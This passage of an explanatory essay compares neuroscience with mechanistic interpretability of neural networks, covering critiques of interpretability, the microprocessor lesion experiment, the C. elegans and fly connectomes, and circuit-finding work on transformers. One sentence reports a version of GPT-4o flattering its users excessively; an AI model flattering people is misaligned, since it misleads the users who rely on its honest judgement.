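"Stagnation" is too strong a word for neuroscience as a whole. Neuroscientists record far more data than they used to, can explain some small circuits well, and have built devices that restore people's speech. But explanations of large systems, and treatments based on them, have not kept pace with the data. This still counts against optimism about interpretability, because it suggests that a shortage of data was only part of the problem.

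### Whether a large network has a short description

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue against mechanistic interpretability. They regard large networks as complex systems, whose behaviour arises from a huge number of weak interactions. Meteorologists do not trace single molecules of air, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no more reason to explain a language model unit by unit. They also doubt that such a large model can be explained briefly enough for a person to grasp. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. If that were possible, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model.

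This is a good argument against expecting a paragraph that could stand in for the whole model, but most explanations have a narrower purpose. Someone can explain how a dictionary is arranged without repeating its definitions, and an account of how a language model looks up facts likewise does not have to list them all. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a shorter account leaves out the rare cases, where AI systems are most likely to do harm. This is a serious problem for someone who has to certify that a model is safe, but it matters much less to a neuroscientist looking for a principle to test in animals, since Hodgkin and Huxley's equations also leave out a great deal about real neurons.

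A greater worry for neuroscience is that a network may perform a task well without containing any simple principle to find. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict them. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. When they trained it further to output the gravitational forces, the forces made no sense, and the law of gravity they implied changed with the part of the data examined. The network had apparently learned a patchwork of rules of thumb, so a researcher looking inside it for Newton's law would not have found it, however good the tools were.

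One such network does not show that all networks are patchworks, and researchers did find a simple mechanism in the curve circuits of InceptionV1. But the result does mean that a network's accuracy is not evidence that it contains a simple explanation. Neuroscientists who train transformers on brain recordings, hoping to learn the brain's principles from them, face the same uncertainty.

Park's claim about irreducibility is more ambitious, because it concerns prediction in principle. His main example is ecology, where nobody can say in advance how an invasive species will behave in a new habitat. He expects the same of an AI agent in a complicated environment, where even its internal data would offer no shortcut to predicting its behavior. Commenters on his essay pointed out that rough predictions might still be possible. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without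 running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win. Another commenter objected that irreducibility makes predictability a yes-or-no question when it is a matter of degree. It is hard to know beforehand whether interpretability researchers will predict well outside familiar conditions, as chemists do, or badly, as ecologists do.

The ecologists whom Park quotes also concede that people can often explain a complex ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight, even if they could not have predicted it. This limits what his argument means for neuroscience. Someone responsible for an AI agent needs to know what it will do before it acts, but a neuroscientist can usually run the network as often as necessary and then study how it produced the result. Irreducibility does not rule out explaining the result afterward.

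### Correlates, mechanisms and explanations

Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, is pessimistic for a different reason. In *Trading places*, his essay for The Transmitter, he says that neuroscience and machine learning have been swapping goals. Neuroscientists increasingly rank models by how well they predict neural activity, while interpretability researchers look for causes inside systems that engineers built only to predict. He thinks neither change will be enough to explain neural systems.

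Gershman illustrates the gap between prediction and explanation with L-DOPA, a drug that eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine but can also cause headaches. A program could learn to predict from a patient's headaches that the symptoms will improve, and it might often be right. But if the patient takes a painkiller for the headache, the drug still works, so headaches no longer predict improvement as dopamine does. He therefore thinks of a causal explanation as a prediction that still holds when someone changes the system. To find one, researchers have to measure and manipulate the system's parts, so a model that only predicts brain activity well cannot replace an explanation.

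Gershman worries that interpretability researchers, despite the advantage of being able to manipulate any part of a network, do so largely with the tools of neuroscience. He cites mathematical results on how many interventions a full account of a circuit could require, and experiments in which an intervention led researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network. Neuroscientists had also seen their standard tools fail on a simple microprocessor. He writes that they still use these tools largely because nobody has devised better ones. This gives some support to the forecast that interpretability will stall. But researchers exposed several of these weaknesses by studying artificial networks, so his argument is also an example of how such work can inform neuroscience.

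Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results from Google DeepMind. In 2023 its researchers spent months on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of units that seemed to carry out one task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those units accounted for less of the model's performance. In March 2025 the company's researchers announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team has since moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards practical problems on which it can measure progress.

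Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from mechanistic interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". They prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop and which studies patterns of activity across many units. If they are right, mechanistic interpretability is a poor use of effort, but researchers could still learn how networks work through representation engineering. Neuroscientists who study the joint activity of large populations of neurons might find those results easier to use than a diagram of individual units. The task of detecting harmful messages also did not test explanation, because a simple baseline can do better at it without showing how the model represents harm.

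Researchers do not agree on what an explanation of a network should look like, which makes the record harder to judge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field relies on concepts and explanatory strategies that it has not examined closely enough. Neuroscientists have a similar difficulty with the word "representation". A group including Krakauer has catalogued the many meanings their colleagues give it and proposed a taxonomy.

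Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four requirements for an explanation. It must concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace how one causes the next, and make claims that an experiment could prove wrong. They justify the project by supposing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Vafa's transformer shows why that supposition is risky, because a patchwork of rules might meet all four requirements and still be too long and irregular for anyone to feel they had understood it.

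### Speed, deadlines and help from AI

Most replies to the sceptics rely on the speed of experiments. The commenter with a background in neuroscience said that a neuroscientist may train mice for months, insert probes, and end up with noisy data from a few animals and some doubt about what the intervention affected. An interpretability researcher, by contrast, can load a model, change one thing, look at as many outputs as necessary and try again. Researchers also know exactly what data a network learned from and what rule adjusted its weights, neither of which anyone knows for a brain. If an explanation is wrong, they can find out the same afternoon by testing it on the same network. This lets them discard bad ideas much faster, though it does not supply the ideas that Frégnac and Krakauer found lacking.

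Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University who works on interpretability, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He takes encouragement from the fact that biologists have not given up. His point about determinism is fair, but people designed the training process, not the mechanisms it produced, so having built a network helps less than he implies.

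Potts also disputes that the field has produced nothing. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a method for seeing what a vision network responded to, then built a classifier that was among the best of its time. More recently, researchers discovered induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, and used the finding to design better networks of another type. To show that interpretability matters more widely, Potts counts almost any careful analysis of a network as interpretability, including informal work that other people would call engineering, which makes his conclusion easier to reach. His specific examples are stronger evidence, and they contradict the claim that the field has produced nothing.

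He concedes more on AI safety, where he has no success story. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows its developers fixed it without tracing any circuit. Many sceptics judge interpretability by whether it will make AI safe in time, and Park said in the discussion of his essay that his main doubt was about speed. He agreed that neuroscience was advancing at a decent rate for a science, but not as fast as AI safety would need. Neuroscientists have no such deadline. If interpretability takes 30 years to produce a good theory of how networks form their representations, it may fail the people who fund it now but still help neuroscientists who study the cortex.

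AI systems may also take over much of the work. According to *The big picture*, AI coding tools already let neuroscientists specify a model in hours instead of months. Such tools will probably speed up interpretability more than neuroscience, because an AI system can run an experiment on a network immediately but has to wait for laboratory experiments on mice. If a shortage of researchers limits interpretability, the parallel with neuroscience weakens as AI systems improve.

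More labour will not shorten an explanation that is inherently long. An AI system might produce a million-page description of a network, check it by experiment and use it to predict the network's behaviour. Interpretability would then have gone a long way towards succeeding by Sharkey and colleagues' practical standard, except that only the AI system would understand the network. A neuroscientist could still use the description by asking for the parts that yield testable predictions about neurons, but would have to trust the AI system's judgement about which parts those were.

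## Tests on systems whose parts can all be measured

Lindsay argued that if researchers cannot explain an artificial network they can measure completely, recording technology is not their only obstacle. Researchers can apply the same test to a computer chip and, less completely, to the nervous systems of small animals.

The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik had made a similar argument as a joke 20 years earlier. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred parts. They buy many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone finds a wire whose removal stops the music, and names the aerial it leads to the Most Important Component. The biologists end up with a full catalogue of parts and connections, which they can use to replace a burnt-out part. But they can't fix a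 radio whose parts are out of tune, because they can't see the tuning in the parts' appearance or connections. An engineer could fix it. Lazebnik thought this was because engineers had a precise, quantitative language for describing circuits, which biologists lacked.

### The microprocessor experiment

Fifteen years later, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a real experiment of this kind on the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip used in early Apple, Atari and Commodore computers. Enthusiasts had already dissolved the casing in acid, photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches). They used this map to build a simulator that tracks every transistor and wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

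Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing.

Engineers know exactly how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard tools of neuroscience would lead them towards this description.

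To imitate lesions, they jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 none of the games started. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The usual logic of lesion studies would label some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", although they belong to circuits for basic operations, such as adding two digits, which one game needs in order to start and another does not.

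To plot tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a nerve impulse. They compared each transistor's rate of impulses with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness. None of the five they examined has a direct role in setting the brightness, and a different chip draws the picture. The tuning probably arose because the game passes through different stages.

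They next looked for correlations among 64 transistors during Space Invaders. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that the transistors work independently. But a model that assumed independence badly mispredicted how often many of them would switch together. Weak correlations can have this effect because they add up. If $N$ transistors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their total activity is

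$$N\sigma^2\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]$$

If 64 transistors had a pairwise correlation of only 0.05 (an illustrative value), the variance would be about four times as large as if they were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlation in real neurons, and often take it as a clue to how the neurons interact. In the chip, it did not reveal what the transistors were computing.

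Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over patches of the chip, much as an electrode picks up the combined signal of many neurons. This produced rhythms that closely resembled brain recordings but were by-products of the computation. They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether adding one signal's past improves predictions of another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

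Dimensionality reduction uses all 3,510 transistors at once and tries to summarise their activity with a few patterns. The version that Jonas and Kording used approximates the data as

$$X \approx WH$$

where $X$ is the activity of every transistor over time, $W$ contains a few patterns of transistors that tend to be active together, and $H$ gives the strength of each pattern at each moment. No entry in $W$ or $H$ can be negative. The researchers settled on six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real and important signals, but someone who has discovered that a chip has a clock still does not know how it adds.

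To analyse the wiring, they used the method from their earlier paper *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), which sorts neurons into types by their positions and connections. They had applied it to a region containing three registers. One group contained the transistors that store digits, two consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, and another controlled the transfer of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. A chip designer would recognise these groups. But the method did not show how the groups work together to carry out an instruction, and the chip physically has only one type of transistor.

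None of these failures came from a shortage of recordings. One problem was the choice of behaviours, since starting a game involves many operations and the researchers could not tie an effect to any one of them. Most of the tools also describe single transistors or overall statistics, but the chip's design is hierarchical. None of the tools included the concept of an adder or an instruction, so the researchers could not use them to search for one.

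### Whether the chip was a fair test

Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning specialist at a French computer science institute, objected in The Economist's *Through a glass, darkly* (2017) that the 6502 is about as different from a brain as it could be. The chip does one thing at a time, whereas a brain does many at once. He added that neuroscientists understand parts of the visual system reasonably well. Jonas accepted both points. He and Kording had advised scepticism about generalising from processors to brains, but they thought many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor, behaves identically every time and is far smaller than most brains.

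But a system that is easier to measure is not necessarily better suited to these tools. The 6502 is a general-purpose processor, so the same transistors do whatever the program requires, and the programs for the three games are stored in memory outside the chip. There is little reason to expect a transistor's activity to relate consistently to anything on the screen. A neuron in the visual cortex has a more constant role, and what the animal learns is stored largely in the connections between its neurons. Tuning curves are therefore more likely to be informative there, as they were for Hubel and Wiesel.

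The experiment therefore shows that the tools can give plausible but misleading results even when the data are complete, but it gives little idea of how often this happens in brains. Trained artificial networks are more like brains, because they work in parallel and store what they learn in their connections. Researchers have reported similar failures when studying these networks.

Another complaint is that Jonas and Kording applied the tools without any hypothesis about how the chip worked. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure does not mean a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialised tools and theories. He compared neuroscientists to the astronomers who catalogued the motions of the planets before Newton explained them. On this view, neuroscientists need data, but they also need theories that predict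 details of the brain's structure from deeper principles.

A hypothesis would certainly have helped. Someone who suspected that part of the chip was a one-digit adder would know that it should satisfy

$$a + b + c = 2c' + s$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the digits to add, $c$ is the carry from the previous column, $s$ is the digit of the answer and $c'$ is the carry to the next column. Each is 0 or 1, so there are only eight combinations of inputs to test. Jonas and Kording agree that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip had them, and they call their own use of the tools "naïve".

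The complaint doesn't weaken their main conclusion that more data would not supply the missing ideas. Joshua Brown had already made a similar argument in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), which imagines researchers studying computers damaged by hammer blows. The researchers learn that a working display needs the video card, but not how the computer works. Brown concluded that neuroscience needed stronger mechanistic theory.

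Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip worked, and they judged each result against that knowledge. This weakens the broader claim suggested by the title "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", that a neuroscientist could not. A laboratory without that knowledge would have planned new experiments after each result, and might eventually have worked out how the chip functioned. Nobody tried this with a team that had never seen the design.

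### What a complete wiring map explained about the worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* provides a test in a real nervous system. In 1986 Sydney Brenner's group in Cambridge published the first wiring map of a whole nervous system, covering the worm's 302 neurons. The group spent 15 years on it, mostly tracing neurons through electron-microscope images by hand with coloured pens (Emmons 2015, *The beginning of connectomics*). The map combines images from several worms and includes about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

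The wiring explained some behaviours well. Even before the full map appeared, the group could see that one set of motor neurons was arranged to drive the worm forwards and another to drive it backwards, with a few command neurons to switch between the two. They confirmed this by killing each kind of neuron with a laser. They also identified probable touch sensors just under the skin, and after they killed these cells, the worm no longer reacted to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. Touch neurons in the head connect to the circuit for moving backwards, and those in the tail to the circuit for moving forwards, so the worm retreats from whatever touches it.

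Researchers found it harder to identify the circuits for other behaviours. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, still described the circuits behind behaviour as incompletely known and the functions of many neurons as unknown. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that the 1986 map had a major gap in the connections of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's body. Even with a complete map, researchers would still have to estimate the sign and strength of each synapse, and they would not know what signals pass between neurons that have no synapse connecting them.

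Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the signals directly. They used 113 worms genetically altered so that neurons could be activated with light and their activity imaged. In each worm, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the others, for up to 40 minutes. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 of the measured pairs, about 6%, met their strict standard for a functional connection, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, possibly through other neurons in between.

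Pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse were more likely to be functionally connected, but a large fraction of these pairs met the equally strict standard for having no functional connection.

To test the wiring map more fairly, Randi and colleagues simulated how a signal should spread along every path in it, estimating from gene activity which synapses excite and which inhibit. They scored the simulation with

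$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the measured response of pair $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average response. Perfect predictions score 1. The simulation scored below zero, so it did worse than predicting the average response for every pair. When the researchers fitted the strength and sign of each synapse to their measurements but allowed no new connections, the score improved but remained poor.

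Some of the missing signals travel outside the wiring. Neurons can release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, and the responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring. They also found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. One neuron, RID, strongly activated three kinds of neuron to which it has no direct synapse. The shortest wired routes to them depend on single contacts that appear in only one of four published maps. These responses were weaker or absent in the mutants, and all three kinds of neuron have receptors for RID's peptides. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of this "wireless" network, inferred from which cells make each peptide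 and which have the matching receptor.

The atlas is limited because the worms were immobilised, and their genetic changes had made them sluggish even when free. Responses varied between worms and between trials, and the researchers stimulated only one neuron at a time, so they could not see how signals combine. The simulation also needed assumptions about how quickly neurons respond, and errors in these would make the wiring look less informative than it is. But the strong responses to stimulating RID do not depend on the simulation. The atlas was also better than the wiring at predicting which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm.

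### A fly model that starts from the wiring

Modellers have had more success with the fruit fly's visual system. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network from the measured connections among 64 cell types in the pathways that detect motion. In simplified form, each model neuron follows

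$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + \sum_j s_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(V_j) + b_i + e_i$$

Here $V_i$ is the neuron's voltage and $e_i$ is its input from the eye, if it has one. The connectome gives $N_{ij}$, the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is +1 if those synapses excite and −1 if they inhibit. Nobody had measured the strength of each synapse, $\alpha_{ij}$, the neuron's speed, $\tau_i$, or its resting level, $b_i$, so these had to be learned in training. Neurons of the same type share these values, which leaves far fewer to learn.

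The researchers trained the network to estimate the motion in film clips, without showing it any recordings from flies. They repeated this 50 times from different starting values, and the trained networks' predictions agreed with physiologists' measurements from 26 earlier studies. For example, the simulated T4 and T5 cells responded to motion in particular directions, as the real cells do.

The predictions depended on the task Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to do, as well as on the wiring. They knew the circuit's purpose because biologists had studied motion detection in insects for decades. In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt had explained how an insect could detect motion by comparing the light at one point with a delayed signal from a neighbouring point. If nobody knew a region's purpose, a modeller would have to guess the task, and training on the wrong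 one might produce the wrong values. Most of the 26 studies were also available before the researchers built the model, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of something new.

Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, made predictions of that more demanding kind. He inferred from the fly's wiring that six little-studied cell types help it see shapes, and that they respond to the local orientation of what it sees. In a broader test in 2025, Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin recorded the visual responses of 91 fly cell types and compared them with predictions from the connectome. The predictions were accurate for some properties, including orientation, but surprisingly poor for others, such as the size of the area a cell responds to.

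### How far wiring fixes activity

A single neuron that excites itself shows why a perfect wiring map can leave activity undetermined. Let $w$ be the strength of the connection according to the map and $g$ the neuron's gain, meaning how strongly it responds to input. Its activity $x$ then follows

$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + wgx \quad\text{so}\quad x(t) = x(0)\,e^{-(1-wg)t/\tau}$$

Suppose $w$ is 1 and $\tau$ is 10 milliseconds. The activity fades with a time constant of 20 milliseconds if the gain is 0.5, and 100 milliseconds if the gain is 0.9. If the gain is 1.1, the activity grows. The wiring map is the same in all three cases, but someone who recorded the neuron once could work out its gain.

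Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem in large networks in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They created a "teacher" network to represent the brain and a "student" network with the same connections but different properties for its individual neurons. They trained the student by adjusting only those properties. The student could learn to produce the teacher's output while its internal activity remained quite different, so the connections often did little to determine the activity in networks with many loops. When they also trained the student to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it could predict the activity of the rest.

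Eduardo Izquierdo and Randall Beer had found the same ambiguity in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior* (2013), which models how the worm steers towards salt. They took a small circuit from the wiring map and searched for neuron properties that would make a simulated worm steer as well as a real one. They found several solutions that worked in different ways, so they proposed experiments to determine which one the worm uses.

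How much the wiring determines also depends on what researchers want to predict. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that in a model of the fly larva, the number and strength of connections govern the overall response, while the exact wiring matters for how inputs are routed and for patterns of activity in the mushroom body, a centre for learning. Lappalainen and colleagues found that their approach is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in brains, because a sparse map rules out more possible circuits.

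### Missing data and missing ideas

Missing data explain much of the failure to predict how signals spread in the worm. The 1986 map did not include neuropeptide signals, and no theory of the synapses could have revealed them. Missing data are also the main obstacle in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's networks, but there, recordings from a few well-chosen neurons may make up for the unmeasured properties of the others.

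The analysis of the microprocessor failed because it lacked the necessary ideas and because its experiments mixed many operations together. Recording the same three games for a year would not have brought Jonas and Kording any closer to the concept of an adder. The fly model succeeded partly because its builders already knew that the circuit detects motion and could use that knowledge to fill in the values they lacked.

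Worm neurons with unknown functions are harder to classify. Researchers may need recordings from freely moving worms, a better idea of what each neuron contributes to behaviour, or both. The atlas can help them choose which neurons to study, but a list of the cells that respond to a neuron does not explain what the worm uses that neuron for.

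## How far full access has taken interpretability

Even with complete data, researchers have a mixed record of explaining artificial networks. They have explained one small network almost completely, and they can follow some of the steps a commercial language model takes to reach an answer. But several of their standard tools produce convincing explanations that turn out to be wrong.

### A small network explained almost completely

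In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that does modular addition, which is addition that wraps around. On a clock, 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. Their clock had 113 hours instead of 12, which gives 12,769 possible sums. They trained the network on 30% of these sums. At first it memorised them and got most of the others wrong. Much later in training it began to get the others right too, a delayed improvement called grokking.

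Nanda and colleagues noticed regular waves in the network's weights and activations, and worked out that it was treating numbers as angles. It represents a number $a$ by the cosine and sine of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. It then combines the two numbers using rules from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

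and gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With $k = 1$ alone, the right answer would score 1 and the number next to it 0.998, which leaves almost no margin for error. The network used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it about −2.

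The network did worse when the researchers removed any one of these five waves, and slightly better when they removed everything else. They also tracked the mechanism through training and found that it grew steadily before the network's answers to new sums improved. Someone who watched only the answers would have thought the network learned the rule suddenly.

The original account did not explain how simple ReLU units multiply cosines, but Chun Hei Yip and colleagues did in 2024. A more serious limit is that the explanation did not cover similar networks. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that after small changes to the design, a network could learn a different procedure for the same task. Nanda's group also had the advantage of studying modular addition, which people already understand. They could recognise a trigonometric identity, whereas the tools that Jonas and Kording tried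 on a microprocessor had no way to identify an adder.

### Following single answers in a commercial model

Nobody has a formula for what a language model should do with an ordinary sentence. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a set of case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. Because the model's units are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, they first trained transcoders as a more readable stand-in for part of each layer. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of part of the network from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. Their transcoders had 30 million features in total.

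For each prompt they then drew an attribution graph showing which features were active, how strongly each one contributed to later features, and how these led to the next word. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" became active before it started the line ending in that word. Suppressing those features made the model end the line with "habit" instead. The model had therefore chosen the rhyme in advance, which surprised the researchers because it produces only one word at a time.

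The team reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this isn't a success rate for language in general. They also cautioned that even a successful graph captures only a small part of what the model is doing. The method takes as given which earlier words the model attends to at each step and does not explain why. It also corrects the transcoders' mistakes with error terms that nobody can interpret. In tests on a smaller research model, the replacement model without those error terms had the same top prediction for the next word as the original only about half the time.

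The researchers had access to every weight and activation, so all of these limits come from the method of analysis. But the Dallas and rabbit cases are real explanations, because the team correctly predicted what would happen if they changed a particular step inside the model.

### Readable designs and proofs

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by training networks that are easier to interpret. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. In each layer, only the eight most active of the 8,192 units they studied can fire at each step. To measure how interpretable the units are, they had a larger language model describe what a unit responds to, then use that description to guess which new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary network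 that predicts text equally well and 50% for chance.

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues found a circuit of 11 units that kept 95% of that probability when they switched off all the other units. One of the 11 represents hunger, and forcing it to a negative value made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. They repeated the search on 15 other prompts. For 14 of these, they met the same standard with 50 or fewer units, and the median circuit had 12.

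These circuits are for single predictions in a very small model, so they give little evidence of how well anyone could interpret a large one. They do support the idea that sparse activity makes a system easier to interpret, which may encourage neuroscientists, because most neurons in the cortex are quiet most of the time.

Other researchers have improved the way they check a circuit. Normally, they run the circuit and the full network on a sample of inputs and compare the outputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead used software that can prove statements about a whole range of inputs at once. For a starting image $x$, they require that

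$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \lVert z - x \rVert \le \epsilon$$

where $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the circuit, $\epsilon$ is the largest change to the image they allow and $\delta$ is the largest disagreement they accept. To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that receives the same image, and have the software prove that the two outputs never drift too far apart. Circuits that researchers had found by sampling often failed the test, and even tiny changes to the image could break their agreement with the network. The tests covered only standard vision models from research on such proofs, which are far smaller than commercial language models.

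### How hard it is to find the right circuit

Suppose a researcher wants to find the smallest group of parts that can reproduce a network's output on its own. Each part is either in the group or out of it, so a network with $n$ parts has $2^n$ possible groups. With 20 parts there are 1,048,576 groups, which a computer testing 1,000 a second could check in about 17 minutes. With 300 parts, roughly the number of neurons in *C. elegans*, there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Testing them all at a billion billion a second would take about $2 \times 10^{72}$ seconds, and the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old.

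A problem with a huge number of possible answers can still be easy to solve. A phone finds the shortest route across a city almost immediately, even though the number of routes is astronomical. But for many versions of the circuit problem, there is very probably no fast method. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that such a method could also solve other problems that computer scientists have tried and failed to solve quickly for decades. Many of the paper's results still hold for shallow networks, or when an approximate answer is enough.

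Looking only for small circuits makes the search easier, but the number of candidates still grows quickly with circuit size. A network of 300 parts contains about 20 billion groups of five, which a computer can search, but $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ groups of ten. Adolfi and colleagues found that this kind of growth is probably unavoidable too.

Neuroscience would face the same obstacle even with perfect recording technology. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argued in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that finding circuits in a cognitive system would still be computationally hard if researchers removed the other obstacles to studying it.

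However, these proofs concern the worst case, so they rule out only a fast method that works on every possible network, including those designed to be difficult. Computers routinely solve large scheduling and chip-checking problems that are just as hard in the worst case, because real examples tend to have structure that software can exploit. Trained networks might also have helpful structure, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it.

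Researchers can also look for a less demanding target, a quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the output and contains at least one part it cannot do without, but it may also include useless parts. To find one, a researcher can consider removing the full network's parts in a fixed order. The full network works and an empty one does not, so at some point removing one more part must break it. By testing the halfway point, then repeatedly testing the middle of whichever half contains the break, the researcher can find that part among 300 in about nine tests. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automatic methods sometimes give interesting results because they are good at finding quasi-minimal circuits.

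People also rarely search blindly. Nanda's group noticed a pattern, guessed the procedure and checked it, and no complexity result rules that out.

Even a successful search may not give a unique answer. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The network has six parts and outputs 1 if an odd number of those parts are 1. Part 1 copies $x_2$, parts 2 and 3 both copy $x_1$, parts 4 and 5 are 1 when the inputs differ, and part 6 is always 0. The network's output always equals $x_2$, and so does the output of each circuit below.

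| Parts in the circuit | Sense in which it is "minimal" |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Removing at least one particular part breaks it |
| 1, 2, 3 | Removing any single part breaks it |
| 2, 4 | Removing any part or combination of parts breaks it |
| 1 | No smaller circuit works |

In the circuit made of parts 1, 2 and 3, parts 2 and 3 cancel each other out, so removing only one of them ruins the output but removing both does not. A researcher who tested one part at a time would conclude that all three were essential.

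### How an intervention can point to the wrong part

Gershman's essay in The Transmitter uses the term "localisation illusion" for an intervention that links a function to the wrong part of a network. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 how activation patching can produce one. Their smallest example has three units and an input $x$:

- The first unit's activation equals $x$, but nothing reads it.
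- The second unit could affect the output strongly, but it is always silent.
- The third unit's activation also equals $x$.

The output is twice the second unit's activation plus the third's. Since the second unit is silent, only the third unit determines the output.

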